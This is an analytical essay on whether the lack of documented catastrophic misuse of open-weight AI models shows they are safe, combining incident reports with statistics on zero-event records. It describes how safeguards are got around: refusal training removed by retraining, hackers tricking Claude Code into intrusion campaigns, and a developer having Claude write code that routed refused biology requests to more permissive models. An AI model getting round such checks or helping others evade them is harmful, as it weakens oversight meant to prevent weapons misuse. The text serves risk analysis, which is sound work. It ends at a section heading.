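# The absence of documented catastrophic misuse of open-weight AI models and what it means

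## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. A person with enough computing power can then run, copy and change the model without asking its developer. Companies and research groups have released many such models since 2023, and critics have warned that terrorists or criminals would use them to kill large numbers of people or do damage on a similar scale. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented such a case: no biological or chemical attack, and no catastrophic cyberattack, that depended on an open-weight model.

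People who favour open release can point to this lack of documented cases as evidence of safety, but others reject that inference. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, granted that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse but added that the absence "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, October 2026) made nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. It also treated such an attack as still to come, and its wording covers all AI, including closed models.

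The claim covers only publicly known catastrophic attacks that used an open-weight model and would have failed or been smaller without it. Governments may know of cases they have not disclosed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that data on biological and chemical risks from AI are often classified, especially when states are the users.

The absence of documented catastrophic misuse does not show that open-weight models have never been misused, have done no harm, or pose no danger, though it is often taken to. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. It also cites text models retrained specifically for malicious tasks. Past events only partly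 show how dangerous the models are, because danger also depends on what could happen. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones, so the same concern applies to them later, without the same safeguards.

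### Open and closed models

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access to AI models, from models that no outsider can use, through chatbots and paid programming interfaces, to releases that include weights, code and training data with no limits on use. Only the three most open levels make the weights public. Most models that people call "open source" come without their training code or data, which is why researchers prefer the term "open-weight".

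A closed model runs on computers that its developer or a licensed host controls. The operator can log requests, refuse them, ban an account or withdraw the model. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, 2026). If those scientists had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no developer would have been able to notice.

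A developer also cannot take back a published model. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository. OpenAI had no way to reverse that release. Repositories can delete their copies, which stops many casual users but does not remove copies that people have saved or reposted. Licence terms are also weak because the developer does not control those copies. Meta forbade military use of its Llama models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway.

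Safeguards also offer limited protection once a model's weights are public. Some are filters on the model's inputs and outputs, which whoever runs the model can leave off. Developers build others into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this by training or altering the model further. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, in which case defenders can only aim to make removal laborious. One promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model is less useful to an attacker who removes its refusals.

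Very large models present a practical obstacle. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, accepts that an individual cannot run a model of 2.8 trillion parameters at home, but treats this as a logistical problem because someone with the means could host a stripped version for others. The host can log how people use the model, but a user who doesn't want to be logged can look for another host.

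All this affects the evidence as well as the risk, because when a model runs privately, nobody can stop or count its misuse.

### A yardstick for "catastrophic"

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. This definition is taken from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws.

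The Act's figures for casualties and property damage suit the present question well, but the rest of its definition is less suitable. The Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which excludes smaller open-weight models however people use them. Its clause on cyberattacks also omits attacks that a person directs with a model's help, which are part of the worry about open weights. From here on, catastrophic misuse therefore means a deliberate attack that in a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or damages or destroys more than $1 billion of property, whatever the size of the model and whether a person or the model directed the attack.

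The threshold of 50 casualties is arbitrary, and an earlier version of the bill set it at 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis. A lower threshold makes the null record more informative because more events could have broken it. If no attack has passed 50 casualties, none has passed 100 or a million. But a lower threshold also puts a gas attack that injures 51 people in the same class as a pandemic that kills millions, though the chances of the two must differ enormously. The dollar threshold is harder to apply than the casualty threshold because estimates of a cyberattack's cost depend on what the estimator includes.

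### Using a model and being enabled by it

A model enabled an attack if the attack would have failed, or been much smaller, without it. Suppose a gang breaks into a power company's network and wrecks $2 billion worth of equipment, and the police find an open-weight model on a seized laptop. The model enabled the attack if none of the gang's members could have got into the network without it and it did the technical work that was beyond them. But if they were experienced intruders who only had it translate their threats and tidy their notes, they would have done the same damage a week later without it. In that case they used the model, but it did not enable the attack.

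The laptop looks much the same in both stories. Telling them apart requires judging what the gang could have done otherwise, and investigators seldom have good evidence for that. Bengio and colleagues face this problem in their survey of cyber threats, where reports of attackers using AI are common but it is rarely possible to say with confidence what the AI contributed.

It also explains how the null record is compatible with reports of deaths linked to AI. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, with links to more than 70 deaths. Those deaths are spread over many incidents and at least 11 tools, and assisting an attack falls short of enabling it. SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" is looser and would probably admit some cases that the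 stricter test rejects. Hardly any real investigation could show beyond dispute that a case meets the stricter test, so part of the null record may come from the test's strictness.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. If someone would succeed 2 percent of the time with a search engine alone, and 5 percent of the time with a search engine and a model, the uplift is 3 percentage points. The figure depends on the baseline, which here is a search engine alone, and on the person's skill, since an expert may gain nothing from help that would greatly improve a beginner's chances.

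Some writers apply the word to models' answers instead of to people. *Guardrails Under Test* graded the difference between models' answers and what a competent person could gather from public sources. This is quicker to measure, but an answer that improves on a web search does not show that its reader would succeed in a laboratory.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already allow. It differs from uplift, which concerns a user, and a model can give a user high uplift even when its release adds little marginal risk. In the story of the unskilled gang, the model gave enormous uplift. But if an equally capable open-weight model had already been available, the gang would have used that one, and the marginal risk of the newer release would be close to zero. SB 53 includes a similar idea, since it leaves out the risk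 from information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

Openness itself can add to the marginal risk. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a US government review of open weights, mentions wider access and easy redistribution as reasons the risk from weapons might rise.

The trouble with judging each release against the one before is that the baseline moves. Write $R_0$ for the risk before any release and $R_k$ for the risk after release number $k$. The marginal risk of that release is $m_k = R_k - R_{k-1}$, and the margins add up to the whole increase:

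$$m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n = R_n - R_0$$

Twenty releases that each add a negligible amount can therefore add a good deal together, as Bengio and colleagues also warn. A developer can truthfully call each step small even if the total is not.

### How short the record is

The absence of documented catastrophic misuse can only cover the period when a suitable model was available. Llama 2 is a common starting point because Meta released it for wide commercial use in July 2023. Other landmark releases came much later.

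| Weights published | Model | Developer | Age in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | 3 years 4 months |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | 2 years 4 months |
| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 1 year 10 months |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 1 year 4 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 4 months |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 1 month |

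The last of these arrived roughly on schedule. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI promised the full weights by November 4, and TechNode reported on November 5 that they were on Hugging Face (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). When the model launched as a paid service in October, Willison described it in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) as the first model planned for open release to score so highly against frontier models.

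"More than three years without a catastrophe" is accurate but somewhat misleading, because the length of the record depends on how capable a model an attack requires. If Llama 2 was already good enough to enable one, the record is 40 months long. If an attack requires something like Kimi K3.1 Pro, the record is about a month long, and hardly anyone has had time to do anything with that model, good or bad.

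### Why there might be no cases

One explanation is low uplift, meaning that the models do not help attackers enough to matter. A lack of information may never have been the main obstacle, or existing tools may already supply it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, leans toward this explanation. It expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

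Alternatively, cases may exist that nobody has recognised. An attack might be mistaken for an accident or a natural outbreak. More plausibly, people would recognise the attack but not learn that a model was involved, because a model running privately leaves no account or log with a provider. Even a case that reaches court comes to light late because, as *Guardrails Under Test* points out, prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier.

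The null record may also reflect a delay before any attack, because open-weight models lag behind closed ones and terrorists and criminals take time to adopt what is available. In a Hudson Institute paper on the Islamic State, Broekaert and Clarke judge the threat from AI by how jihadist groups adopted earlier technologies, but they still single out open-source models as a problem counterterrorism agencies have not solved.

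Then there is luck. Attacks may have been possible, and even fairly likely, and the world may have escaped them by chance.

A fifth explanation, which has little to do with AI, is that very few people attempt attacks of this kind. A model could offer substantial uplift and still have no documented catastrophic misuse because hardly anyone who wanted to cause a catastrophe was using it.

People often argue as if one of the five must be right, but they can all be true at once. A rough product shows why. Let $A$ be the number of serious attempts per year by people with access to a capable open-weight model, and $T$ the number of years such a model has been available. Let $s$ be the chance that the model turns an attempt that would have failed into a catastrophe, and $d$ the chance that the public learns of the model's role. The expected number of documented cases is then

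$$N = A \times T \times s \times d$$

With invented values of 4 attempts a year, 1.5 years, a 5 percent chance and an 80 percent chance, $N$ is 0.24 cases. Zero is then the most likely result, even though no single factor is extremely small. If $s$ rises from 5 to 50 percent, $N$ becomes 2.4 and zero becomes somewhat unlikely.

The explanations have different implications for the coming years. Low uplift lasts only until a more capable model is released, which can happen overnight. The scarcity of attempts depends on people's motives, which a new release may not change, although an easier method might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. If the cause is a lag, it will end with time. If the main reason is poor detection, a case may already have occurred without being documented.

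## The incident record up to December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, no public report describes a catastrophic attack that an open-weight model enabled. Nobody can prove outright that there has been none, because nobody keeps a full register of attacks and the tools used in them. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on October 15, gives the claim some support, because it still treated that event as something to predict and was written by specialists who had every reason to mention a case if they knew of one. For the seven weeks since then, the claim rests on the lack of any news of such an attack. That is good evidence against a mass poisoning but weaker evidence against a cyberattack, which victims can take months to discover or admit.

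Smaller cases of misuse are common. Most of the well-documented ones involve closed models, partly because the companies that run those models can see how people use them.

### Plots and attacks by extremists

The newest collection of cases is *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published on October 28, 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. The researchers looked for violent plots in which people used AI chatbots to prepare an attack, and set aside the much larger body of AI-made propaganda. They concentrated on Europe and North America, which leaves out groups such as Boko Haram, whose members told Cambridge researchers that they use chatbots a lot. The analysis gives a count of "at least eleven" plots in the two regions since the start of 2025 but covers twelve.

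In late August, Montreal police arrested a teenager whom they suspected of planning a school attack. They alleged that he had used AI in the "potential planning" but released few other details. Outsiders can therefore know that a case involved AI long before they know whether the AI supplied anything useful. They also can't tell which kind of model a plotter used from the word "chatbot", because it covers both ChatGPT and an open-weight model on a laptop.

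Tech Against Terrorism's tracker, the source of the earlier figure of more than 70 deaths, has a broader scope than ICCT's collection. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), it covers public cases in which AI was an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The last category can include attackers with no political cause. The tracker's more than 30 cases probably include some of ICCT's plots, so adding the two collections together would probably count some plots twice.

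The figure averages a little over two deaths per case. Because the total is not broken down by case and leaves out the injured, it cannot by itself rule out a single attack with more than 50 casualties. But an attack that large would be conspicuous, and no public account attributes one to help from an open-weight model. The tracker's count of at least 11 AI tools also does not separate open models from closed ones.

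Individual cases give a better idea of what the help consists of. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes three from 2025:

- In January, a person who used generative AI in planning died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas.
- In May, a 16-year-old who carried out a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, used it to draft his manifesto and prepare for the attack.
- In June, a suspect arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York claimed to have "used AI" to help make it.

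GNET cautions that it is difficult to determine what difference the AI made in any of the three attacks. The attackers used a knife or explosives, which people have long used without AI, and a stabbing needs almost no technical help. The New York case is the only one in which a model might have supplied missing knowledge, but the evidence is the suspect's own claim.

There is also some evidence of interest in worse weapons. The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how to make poisons or biological weapons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Asking how to make a weapon is far from trying to make one, and some of these people may have been curious or testing the chatbot.

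### Biological research on a closed model

The cases closest to catastrophic misuse in subject, though not in harm, come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on September 10, 2026. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they cannot show how common misuse is. Five of them concern biology, and all five involved Claude, a closed model.

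In May 2026 an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes to the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, that could help it spread and evade immunity. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. The request would normally have gone through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service covert access to AI models. Headlines such as ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) made the outcome sound more clear-cut than it was.

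Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform then began using more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The research continued, and Claude helped edit the write-ups.

The other four cases went further with less resistance:

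- One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged the uplift limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.
- Another user had the much stronger Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters let it through because the application focused on weakening the virus.
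- Two projects on venoms and toxins ran largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts working on new compounds with possible medical uses.

None of this is an attack, or even evidence that anyone planned one. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company does not treat the five cases as a sign that Claude-assisted biological threats are imminent.

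These scientists also had training, colleagues and, in some cases, access to high-containment laboratories, so a model that saved them a few hours of grant writing did not make their research possible. A model that enabled a novice to do such research would be far more worrying, but none of the five cases shows this.

The chikungunya case bears indirectly on open-weight models. The platform's developer responded to refusals by automatically switching models. Anthropic does not name the substitute models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were open-weight. But a user willing to switch can move to an open-weight model as easily as to a rival's service.

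### Missiles, drones and self-hosted models

One of Anthropic's conventional weapons cases came closer to a real attack than any of the biological ones. A cell in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and other missile designs. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours went back to Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon.

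If that rocket had worked and the cell had fired it into a crowd, there would be serious arguments for and against saying that a closed model had enabled a mass-casualty attack. The cell used the model for work that would otherwise have needed engineers. But Anthropic says the people in its weapons-building cases already had the hardware and expertise with it, and an organisation able to build rockets might have found a programmer.

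In two other cases, people paired Claude with a model that ran on their own equipment. A China-based defence researcher used Claude to build targeting software for electronic warfare and for suppressing air defences, and connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. In the second case, Russia-based freelancers designed a drone swarm in which a small language model on each drone would control when it attacked, observed or returned. They tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards.

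Anyone who runs a model on their own equipment must have its weights, so both models may have been open-weight. However, Anthropic identifies neither, and an institute could also have trained its own. These are among the few documented cases of private model use in weapons work, and Anthropic learned of them because the same people were also using Claude. Neither case includes a reported attack.

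### Cyber intrusions with Claude

There are many more documented cases of cyber misuse. In a separate analysis, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That number depends on how hard the company looked as well as how much misuse there was.

The best-known case is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as GTG-1002. That September, Chinese state-backed hackers had tricked Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* describes it as the first public report of a Claude-powered agent targeting several companies' systems. The agent carried out most of the operation, whereas earlier hackers had asked chatbots for advice. The purpose was espionage,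 and neither account describes any destruction.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, worked in the same way. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage operation took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

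Some of these intrusions may well count as enabled. Anthropic argues that individuals now sustain campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, and a campaign meets that part of the definition if it would have been much smaller without the model. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it polices them well, but it also has the logs, and few others can judge the claim.

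The intrusions do not meet the other criteria, because Claude is a closed model and stolen records do not fit a threshold based on property damaged or destroyed, however much the theft costs the victims. The closest case to physical danger was at an energy company, where the intruders claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

### Chinese hackers and DeepSeek

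The strongest evidence about an open-weight model concerns DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1 and other downloadable models. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported findings by TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, and NDTV republished the story as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to develop malicious software. The firm had obtained scripts and logs that showed hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations.

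TeamT5 named three groups. Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws. Huapi used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. Teleboyi used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. The researchers had not yet seen an incident involving the more powerful Kimi K3 and thought it too expensive for hackers to run. If they are right, the most capable open-weight models have rarely been used in recorded incidents so far, even by well-resourced users.

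The doubling is hard to interpret because NDTV gives neither a starting number nor the dates of the comparison, and attacks could have increased for other reasons, such as new orders from the groups' government sponsors. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites Taiwanese government figures of 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against official networks in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, and 2.63 million a day in 2025, a rise of about 10 percent. An attempt in those figures is much smaller than what TeamT5 calls an attack, so both sets of numbers can be right.

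The claim that these groups use AI at all is better corroborated. TrendAI Research, a second security firm, found in *How APTs Are Weaponizing Trust in the Age of AI* (2026) that China-aligned groups used generative AI in the first half of 2026 to improve exploits and build malware.

It is unclear from the published account whether the hackers ran DeepSeek on their own machines or used it as an online service. TeamT5 pointed to the models' low running costs and ease of customisation, which suit hackers who host their own copies, but people who pay for a service also care about cost. The distinction matters because if the groups used DeepSeek's own service, the company could have logged their requests and cut them off, and the attacks did not depend on the weights being public.

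A smaller case shows that attackers do use the service. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai who had used the developer's own API to connect DeepSeek to a program that let it search for targets and attack them without supervision. In a session in May 2026, the agent looked through a list of more than 25,000 exposed systems in China, probed about 40 and found three with vulnerable software, but failed to break into any. Working by hand, the hacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

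Unit 42 considers the agent's failure a narrow one, because weaker settings on the targets would have let it in. That is a fair warning about future attempts, but the agent relied on publicly known flaws and other people's attack code, and a successful break-in would still have been far from catastrophic. The agent also revealed the operation by accidentally starting a file server that exposed the hacker's tools and logs.

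DeepSeek is better described as speeding up the state-affiliated groups' work than as enabling it. The groups were experienced before they adopted it, and much of what they delegated was routine. Lee describes a Chinese contractor group that used a large scanning system built by human engineers from 2018 until June 2026, breaking into US Department of Energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health during that time. Chinese groups could evidently run large-scale espionage without a language model. The argument that AI enabled attacks rests on TeamT5's finding that it also helped with advanced malware. If half of the current attacks would not have happened without AI, the campaign would have been much smaller without it, although no single attack in it comes near the yardstick.

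The marginal risk from open weights is even smaller. TeamT5 also found a group that used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems, and another firm, CyCraft, found a seller of hacking tools using ChatGPT. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said Western models were highly sought after but took much more effort to misuse. DeepSeek therefore attracts these hackers largely because its safeguards are weak. The developer chose those safeguards, and a closed model could have equally weak ones.

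Over four days in early July 2026, an attack system with up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. It then turned toward the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion but reported no disruption. The Israeli security firm Dream called the operation the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government but could not determine which model it used, as Lee recounts, and nobody else has established what kind of model it was. The attackers built the system from two open-source agent frameworks, which are programs that direct a model through a series of steps. Such frameworks can also run on closed models, so their use doesn't show that the model was open-weight.

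### The main cases compared

| When | Actor | Model | Model's role | Harm | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to July 2026 | Attackers in Tech Against Terrorism's 30-plus cases | At least 11 tools, open and closed not separated | Operational assistant | More than 70 linked deaths in total | Public reports |
| September 2025 | Chinese state-backed hackers | Closed (Claude Code) | Ran most of the intrusion campaign | Espionage against about 30 targets | Anthropic's disclosure |
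| Reported September 2026 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Closed (Claude) | Found ways in, extracted data | Mass data theft and extortion | Anthropic's investigation |
| From May 2026 | Virologists using a covert access platform | Closed (Claude), then unnamed substitutes | Editing of research documents after a blocked grant request | None reported | Anthropic's automated filter |
| Reported September 2026 | Weapons cell in Yemen | Closed (Claude Code) | Wrote guidance software | None reported; test firing apparently failed | Anthropic's investigation |
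| Reported September 2026 | China-based defence researcher | Closed (Claude) plus an unnamed self-hosted model | Built targeting software | None reported | Anthropic's investigation |
| May 2026 | Lone hacker in Zhuhai | Open-weight (DeepSeek), used as a service | Chose targets and attacked them | None from the AI; data theft from three organisations by hand | The agent exposed its own files |
| July 2026 | Unidentified intruders in Taiwan | Unknown | Ran a near-autonomous intrusion | 85 accounts and 2,500 personnel records | Dream's research |
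| Reported August 2026 | Chinese state-affiliated groups | Open-weight (mainly DeepSeek), hosting unclear | Reconnaissance, exploits, malware | Espionage; attacks more than doubled | Scripts and logs that TeamT5 obtained |

No row meets every part of the definition. The death toll in the first row combines more than 30 cases, and nobody has publicly shown that an open-weight model was necessary to any of them. The Yemeni cell was trying to build weapons that could kill more than 50 people, but it used a closed model and its rocket apparently failed. The two rows with a confirmed open-weight model are both cyber cases with no reported deaths or destroyed property. In one of them, the hacker used DeepSeek as a service. The biological row involves scientists doing their jobs, with no attack or known plan for one.

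The table also covers a narrower range of harm than the public debate does. People used AI in cases involving knives, bombs, rockets and data theft, all of which existed before AI. The table includes no chemical or biological attacks, whether with an open, closed or unidentified model.

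## What statistics can infer from zero observed events

If a documented attack would make people more confident that open-weight models are dangerous, the lack of one must make them at least slightly less confident. This is because the probability of danger before anyone looks is an average of its probability after finding an attack and its probability after finding none, weighted by how likely each result is. If the first is above the average, the second must be below it. The common reply to people who treat the null record as a sign of safety, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is therefore false as a general rule.

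How far below depends on how likely an attack was to happen and come to light if the models were dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives the amount. For two rival hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{no event})}{P(H_2 \mid \text{no event})} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(\text{no event} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{no event} \mid H_2)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone thinks open-weight models are equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that harmless models never enable an attack. If dangerous models had a 90 percent chance of producing a documented attack by now, the absence of one lowers the probability of danger from 50 percent to 9 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance, the probability of danger falls to 47 percent.

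The slogan became popular in medicine as a warning against reading small trials as proof that two treatments work equally well. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) gives the example of a trial of treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800, so it had only a 5 percent chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. The researchers declared the treatments equally effective, even though their data allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart. By Bayes' rule, the slogan holds in this case, because a trial that would almost certainly miss a real difference gives almost no evidence against one.

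They also doubted that a lack of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake. One of their examples was whether people could catch BSE, or mad cow disease, from cattle. Seven months later, the British government announced that some people had probably caught it that way.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer argues that absence can count as evidence even when people had not strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the distant past rarely expect to find a particular trace, but they still argue from its absence. Brewer thinks they are right to, because the absence prompts them to investigate related assumptions. For open-weight models, these include assumptions about how many people attempt attacks and whether investigators would notice a model's role.

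### The chance of an empty record

Suppose attacks happen independently of one another at a hazard rate of $h$ per year. Divide $T$ years into $n$ short intervals, each with a chance of about $hT/n$ of containing an attack. As the intervals get shorter, the chance that all of them pass without an attack approaches a simple formula:

$$\left(1 - \frac{hT}{n}\right)^n \to e^{-hT}$$

Kipping (2021), in *Black Swans in Astronomical Data*, uses the same formula for rare astronomical anomalies and notes that periods without an event are unlikely to last much longer than $1/h$. If an attack happens once every ten years on average, the probability of seeing none is 61 percent over five years but only 2 percent over forty.

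To find the highest hazard that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record, set the chance of that record at 5 percent and solve for $h$:

$$e^{-hT} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983. They wrote it as $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of patients treated without a given complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No patient in any of the series had lost a limb or died because a surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk still ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest.

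For open-weight models, the sample size is measured in years of exposure instead of patients, so the bound depends on when a model good enough to enable an attack first became available.

| First suitable model | Exposure by early December 2026 | 95 percent upper bound, attacks a year | Chance of no attack if the true rate is one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.4 years | 0.88 | 3% |
| R1 | 1 year 10 months | 1.6 | 16% |
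| gpt-oss-120b | 1 year 4 months | 2.2 | 26% |
| Some model released six months ago | 6 months | 6 | 61% |
| Kimi K3 | 4 months | 9 | 72% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 month | 36 | 92% |

These bounds are weak, since even over the longest exposure period, a record of zero events is compatible with an average of almost one catastrophic attack a year. They also assume that attacks are independent. If attacks come in pairs because one inspires another, a record of zero becomes more likely at the same average rate, and every bound in the table doubles.

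A high upper bound does not mean the risk is high. Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, made this point about a particle collider that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated an upper bound on the risk from not having seen something that a greater risk would have produced, but the true risk could still have been zero. Kent suggested asking whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk equaled the bound. If they wouldn't, the bound alone is not reassuring enough. Hardly anyone would accept 0.88 catastrophic attacks a year, so the case for the safety of open-weight models needs other evidence.

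### How much the prior matters

A best estimate of the hazard requires a prior, a view of how likely each possible hazard was before the record began. The classic shortcut is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of an event in the next trial as $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ events in $n$ trials. If each year since Llama 2 counts as a trial, then $s = 0$ and $n = 3.4$, and the chance of a catastrophic attack in the coming year is $1/5.4$, or 19 percent.

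The 19 percent figure depends more on Laplace's rule than on the record. The rule assumes that every probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start, so in July 2023 it would have given a 50 percent chance of a catastrophic attack within a year. Someone who thought that estimate absurd in 2023 has no reason to accept 19 percent now, because it rests on the same assumption.

Other priors lead to very different estimates:

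| Prior | Chance of an attack in the first year | Chance in the coming year, after 3.4 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace's rule) | 50% | 19% |
| Jeffreys, another standard "neutral" prior | 50% | 11% |
| Centred on 1.5 percent, firmly held | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Centred on 1.5 percent, loosely held | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The firmly held prior is equivalent to having already seen one attack in 67 years, and the loosely held prior is equivalent to having seen a tenth of an attack in 6.7 years.

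Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same sensitivity in a medical example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An older contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer, caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 people. A new agent had caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. Using a prior centred on the old agent's risk, Winkler and colleagues got a best estimate of 0.022 percent, about an eightieth of that bound.

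They recommend using existing knowledge in the prior and warn against treating an upper bound as a cautious estimate, because doing so can understate a risk. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder. Using a best estimate of that rate, informed by medical experts, gave 5.3 percent.

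The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A regulator who took 0.88 attacks a year as the normal rate, introduced a new safeguard and then saw three years without an attack might credit the safeguard with preventing two or three catastrophes, when there may well have been none to prevent.

### Comparing specific claims

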